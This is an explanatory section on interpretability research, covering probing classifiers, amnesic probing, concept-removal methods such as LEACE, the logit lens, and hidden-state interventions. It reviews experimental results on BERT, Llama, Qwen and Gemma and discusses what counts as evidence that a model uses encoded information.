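The multiple-choice tests need a similar check. For BBQ, a researcher could use the examples that trained the knowledge probe to fit one constant for each letter and one for the "undetermined" option, then add these constants to the model's scores. If accuracy on the age questions rises from 59.9% to nearly 89%, the gap came from a bias toward or against particular letters or the "undetermined" option. Accuracy that stays in the sixties would mean the hidden states held information about the answers that these scores lacked.

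The correction seems likely to close much of the gap on BBQ. Gemma's gap in Inside-Out looks harder to close this way, because it appears in comparisons between answers to the same question, and because P(True) did not remove it.

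## Does the model use what a classifier can read?

Even if a hidden state contains the right answer, later layers may not use it. A probe can't show whether they do, because it replaces the rest of the network with its own classifier. Researchers therefore change the hidden state and check whether the model's answers change.

### Properties that the training task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense can't help there, because it is the same in every example. They made similar versions with only singular subjects and only singular objects, and compared each with an equally large random sample of the full data. An MLP probe then had to read the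 property from the networks' sentence vectors. These are the accuracies in percent for one of the four designs, where guessing gives 50%:

| Property | Probe accuracy if the property varied in training | If it never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. When networks of the same design started from random word vectors and were trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But networks can pick up useless information in training. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" elsewhere in half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in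 smaller networks.

The result only partly applies to language models. Pre-training rewards predicting every kind of word, so tense is useful for some predictions. Whether the model uses tense for a given answer is still an open question.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from BERT's hidden states. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting them should make its predictions worse. The procedure has four steps:

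1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. For a direction w of length 1, the new state is h′ = h − (h · w)w, which has no component left along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered states, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier does barely better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

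Any large change to a model's hidden state can make its predictions worse, so a control removes the same number of random directions. The table gives results in percent for the last layer of the smaller BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
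|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but deleting this information doesn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowers that accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowers it by about 4. We can conclude little from the first row, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all the information.

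Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell most for particles, from 96.4% to 18.7%, and almost as much for conjunctions, from 78.0% to 4.3%. For nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If only the tag was missing, this should repair the damage. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, which reached 73.8%. (They call this control selectivity, but it has nothing to do with random labels.)

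### What removal takes out by accident

A probe trained to detect one property may also rely on another that tends to occur with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the first property alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof applies to linear classifiers that place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the second property helps classify those examples, the classifier gives it some weight.

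Suppose a network stores a person's profession in one number and gender in another, and predicts the profession from the sign of the first number alone. Two people with the same profession have the states (1, 2) and (1, −2). Because profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the gender probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing this direction from the states changes them to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The network now gets the first person's profession wrong, although it never used gender.

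Neither control in amnesic probing would reveal this mistake. In a state with hundreds of numbers, removing a few random directions would barely affect the information about profession. Restoring gender would undo the damage, since a retrained output layer could add 0.96 for the first person and subtract 0.96 for the second, making the first number 0.64 for both. Kumar and colleagues experimented on classifiers that didn't use the property being removed, and found that removal either lowered their accuracy or made them start using that property.

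The large number of directions causes a separate problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with the original method and two newer ones. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, the difference between the average state for that tag and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. These are the percentages of words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the result for equally many random directions after the slash:

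| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, removing random directions now reduced performance more than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. The newer methods removed at most 45 directions and still reduced a linear probe's accuracy to roughly the majority baseline. The results from the newer methods support the claim that BERT's output layer uses parts of speech, but the loss for the 45 tags is 23 to 29 points rather than 82.

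Correlated features remain a problem for the newer methods. To make a property unpredictable, a method has to remove anything else in the hidden state that helps predict it. For example, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so deleting the role must also delete some information about position.

### What removal leaves behind

Many researchers use a quicker version of the test and remove only the direction their probe found. If the model's accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that the model didn't need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that this conclusion holds only if the information is gone, and that researchers can check this by training a new probe on the altered states.

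Removing the direction a probe reads usually doesn't remove the information from the hidden state. Suppose the state contains the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the model uses the second copy, its answers don't change. If it uses the first, its answers get much worse even though the value is still there. Neither result shows whether the model needs the value.

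Jiang tested this on five kinds of four-layer network with 128 numbers per hidden state. The tasks included tracking whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones, the order of three items through a series of shuffles, and how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the Transformer still lost close to a third of its accuracy.

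Jiang then removed up to 100 directions, one at a time, retraining the probe after each. Drops in the model's accuracy are given on a scale where 100% is a fall to chance. On the bit and shuffle tasks, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the information had seemed unused. It seemed essential once many directions were removed, because accuracy fell by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 3.9%.

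The reversal is less certain than it looks from these numbers, because in seven of the ten combinations at least some runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions before the probe fell to chance. For one recurrent network on the bit task, a new probe was still 86% accurate after the removal, although the model had lost 97%. By the paper's own argument, that loss can't show that the model needed the information. The evidence is clearest for Mamba-2, a newer recurrent-style design. Its probes fell to chance, and the model lost 97% and 98% on the two tasks.

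The probed value in these tasks is also the answer, and most of the removals were at the last layer. An output layer that takes weighted sums can't read what no linear probe can read, so a large loss is expected there. But one run of the original Mamba had a surprising result. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe got 51.4%, with chance at 50%, yet the model still solved the bit task. The answer may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

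Larger models are harder to test this way. Jiang fine-tuned pre-trained models with 130 and 160 million parameters on these tasks, and removing up to 256 directions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

Other researchers leave the information in place and follow it through the network. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

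Linear probes at the word's last token were more than 80% accurate at most layers on words absent from the probes' training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen stayed below 80%. So some of the information is lost between the two positions, but a probe could still read far more than the model's answers showed.

These accuracies need a stricter baseline, because Acharya and colleagues found that word length alone helps to predict the count. Testing on new words doesn't stop a probe from using word length.

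Datta and colleagues looked for where the right count gets lost by applying the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. In about 100 prompts that the smaller Qwen got wrong, the last layer raised the probability of "1" by roughly 30 percentage points. In the smaller Llama, the last layer shifted probability by about 7 points towards the wrong answer. They conclude that late components suppress the right count.

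Selecting prompts that the model answers wrongly makes a late shift towards the wrong answer more likely to appear. A constant preference for "1" would also look like suppression whenever the right count is 2 or 3, even if the last layer never used the count. That preference would be an ordinary label bias, which correcting the output scores might partly fix.

The study's interventions offer weaker support. They copied components' outputs from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different word or letter. No attention head stood out as carrying the count to the end of the prompt. Copying one head in Qwen's last layer moved the model 10 to 15% away from the right answer, on a scale where 100% is the full difference between the two runs. A more direct test would switch off the suspected components and count how many wrong answers become right, but the study doesn't test remedies.

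### Moving a hidden state into another run

If the later layers can use what a hidden state contains, moving that state into another run should change that run's answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve school maths problems in writing and saved the hidden states. They then ran the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the state at the end of this direct prompt with a saved one. Without a replacement, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% right with the direct prompt and 84.6% with written reasoning. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one replacement produced the right answer.

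That figure comes from trying every token at about half the layers, often thousands of attempts per question. The success rate of single replacements is more informative. In Llama it was 18% to 33% depending on the layer, well above 8.7%. When the researchers swapped the successful states for random vectors of the same length, the model still gave the right answer in 20.7% of those cases, so disturbing the model can't by itself explain most successes.

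But the saved state may not have contained the answer. States from verbs worked 42% of the time, compared with only 13% for states from numbers used in a calculation. States from early in the reasoning worked best. After a successful replacement, the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction. In those cases, the new state may have given it a useful start, or merely caused it to work through the problem.

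The follow-up from November, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended this to 25 tasks. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had produced the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. They rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length. These are the average accuracies in percent:

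| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, unchanged | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Rotated to the average of the failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

The rotation changes the answers, and the models wrote only 19 tokens on average, compared with about 200 or more when reasoning in full. But the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", the successful states are those that make the model say "yes", so the direction may simply push it towards that word. This would also explain why an average direction for the whole task doesn't help, since different questions need different answers. When the researchers trained a predictor to find the direction from the direct prompt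 alone, accuracy didn't improve.

The maths problems are harder to explain this way because Llama wrote out short calculations for them, averaging 39 tokens. For the other tasks, researchers could build directions from states that produce a particular wrong answer. If those directions worked equally well, the rotation would be carrying whichever answer the researchers had selected. The same problem affects KAPPA, which steers a model towards answers that a probe may have learned from its labels.

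### What would count as evidence of use

If a probe succeeds at layer 10, the information is available there, but layer 11 may not use it. A correct answer shows that something relevant reached the output, but not where the model computed it or from what. For example, Qwen always answers "1", which is correct for every word that contains the letter once.

Evidence that a model uses a property has to come from an intervention whose effect the researcher can predict. Switching the property to its opposite allows a more specific prediction than deleting it. In "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", deleting the subject's number from BERT's representation should make BERT less sure of the verb, but many other kinds of damage could have the same effect. Changing the number to plural should make BERT choose "lock" over "locks".

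*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on such sentences. It used separate probes, trained on other data, to check whether each intervention had changed the subject's number and left the number of the other noun ("keys") unchanged. At BERT's last layer, switching scored a perfect 1.00 for changing the subject's number, while deletion with the same classifiers scored 0.33. Part of that gap may be because the checking probes weren't trained on subjects without a number. Neither method was precise, as switching scored 0.72 and deletion 0.78 for leaving the other noun unchanged. After switching, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to almost zero, so it nearly always chose the verb for the opposite number.

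This is good evidence that BERT's output layer uses the altered directions. It is weaker evidence about how BERT uses the subject's number, because the state at the masked position may already represent the chosen verb by the last layer. A stronger experiment would change the state at "boy" in an earlier layer and check that the verb changes as it does when "boys" replaces "boy" in the sentence. It would also check that a prediction that shouldn't depend on number stays the same, and that random changes of the same size don't have a similar effect.

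If the verb doesn't change, the researcher still needs to train new probes on the later layers before concluding that the model ignores the property. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. BERT could recover most of the deleted information from what was left.
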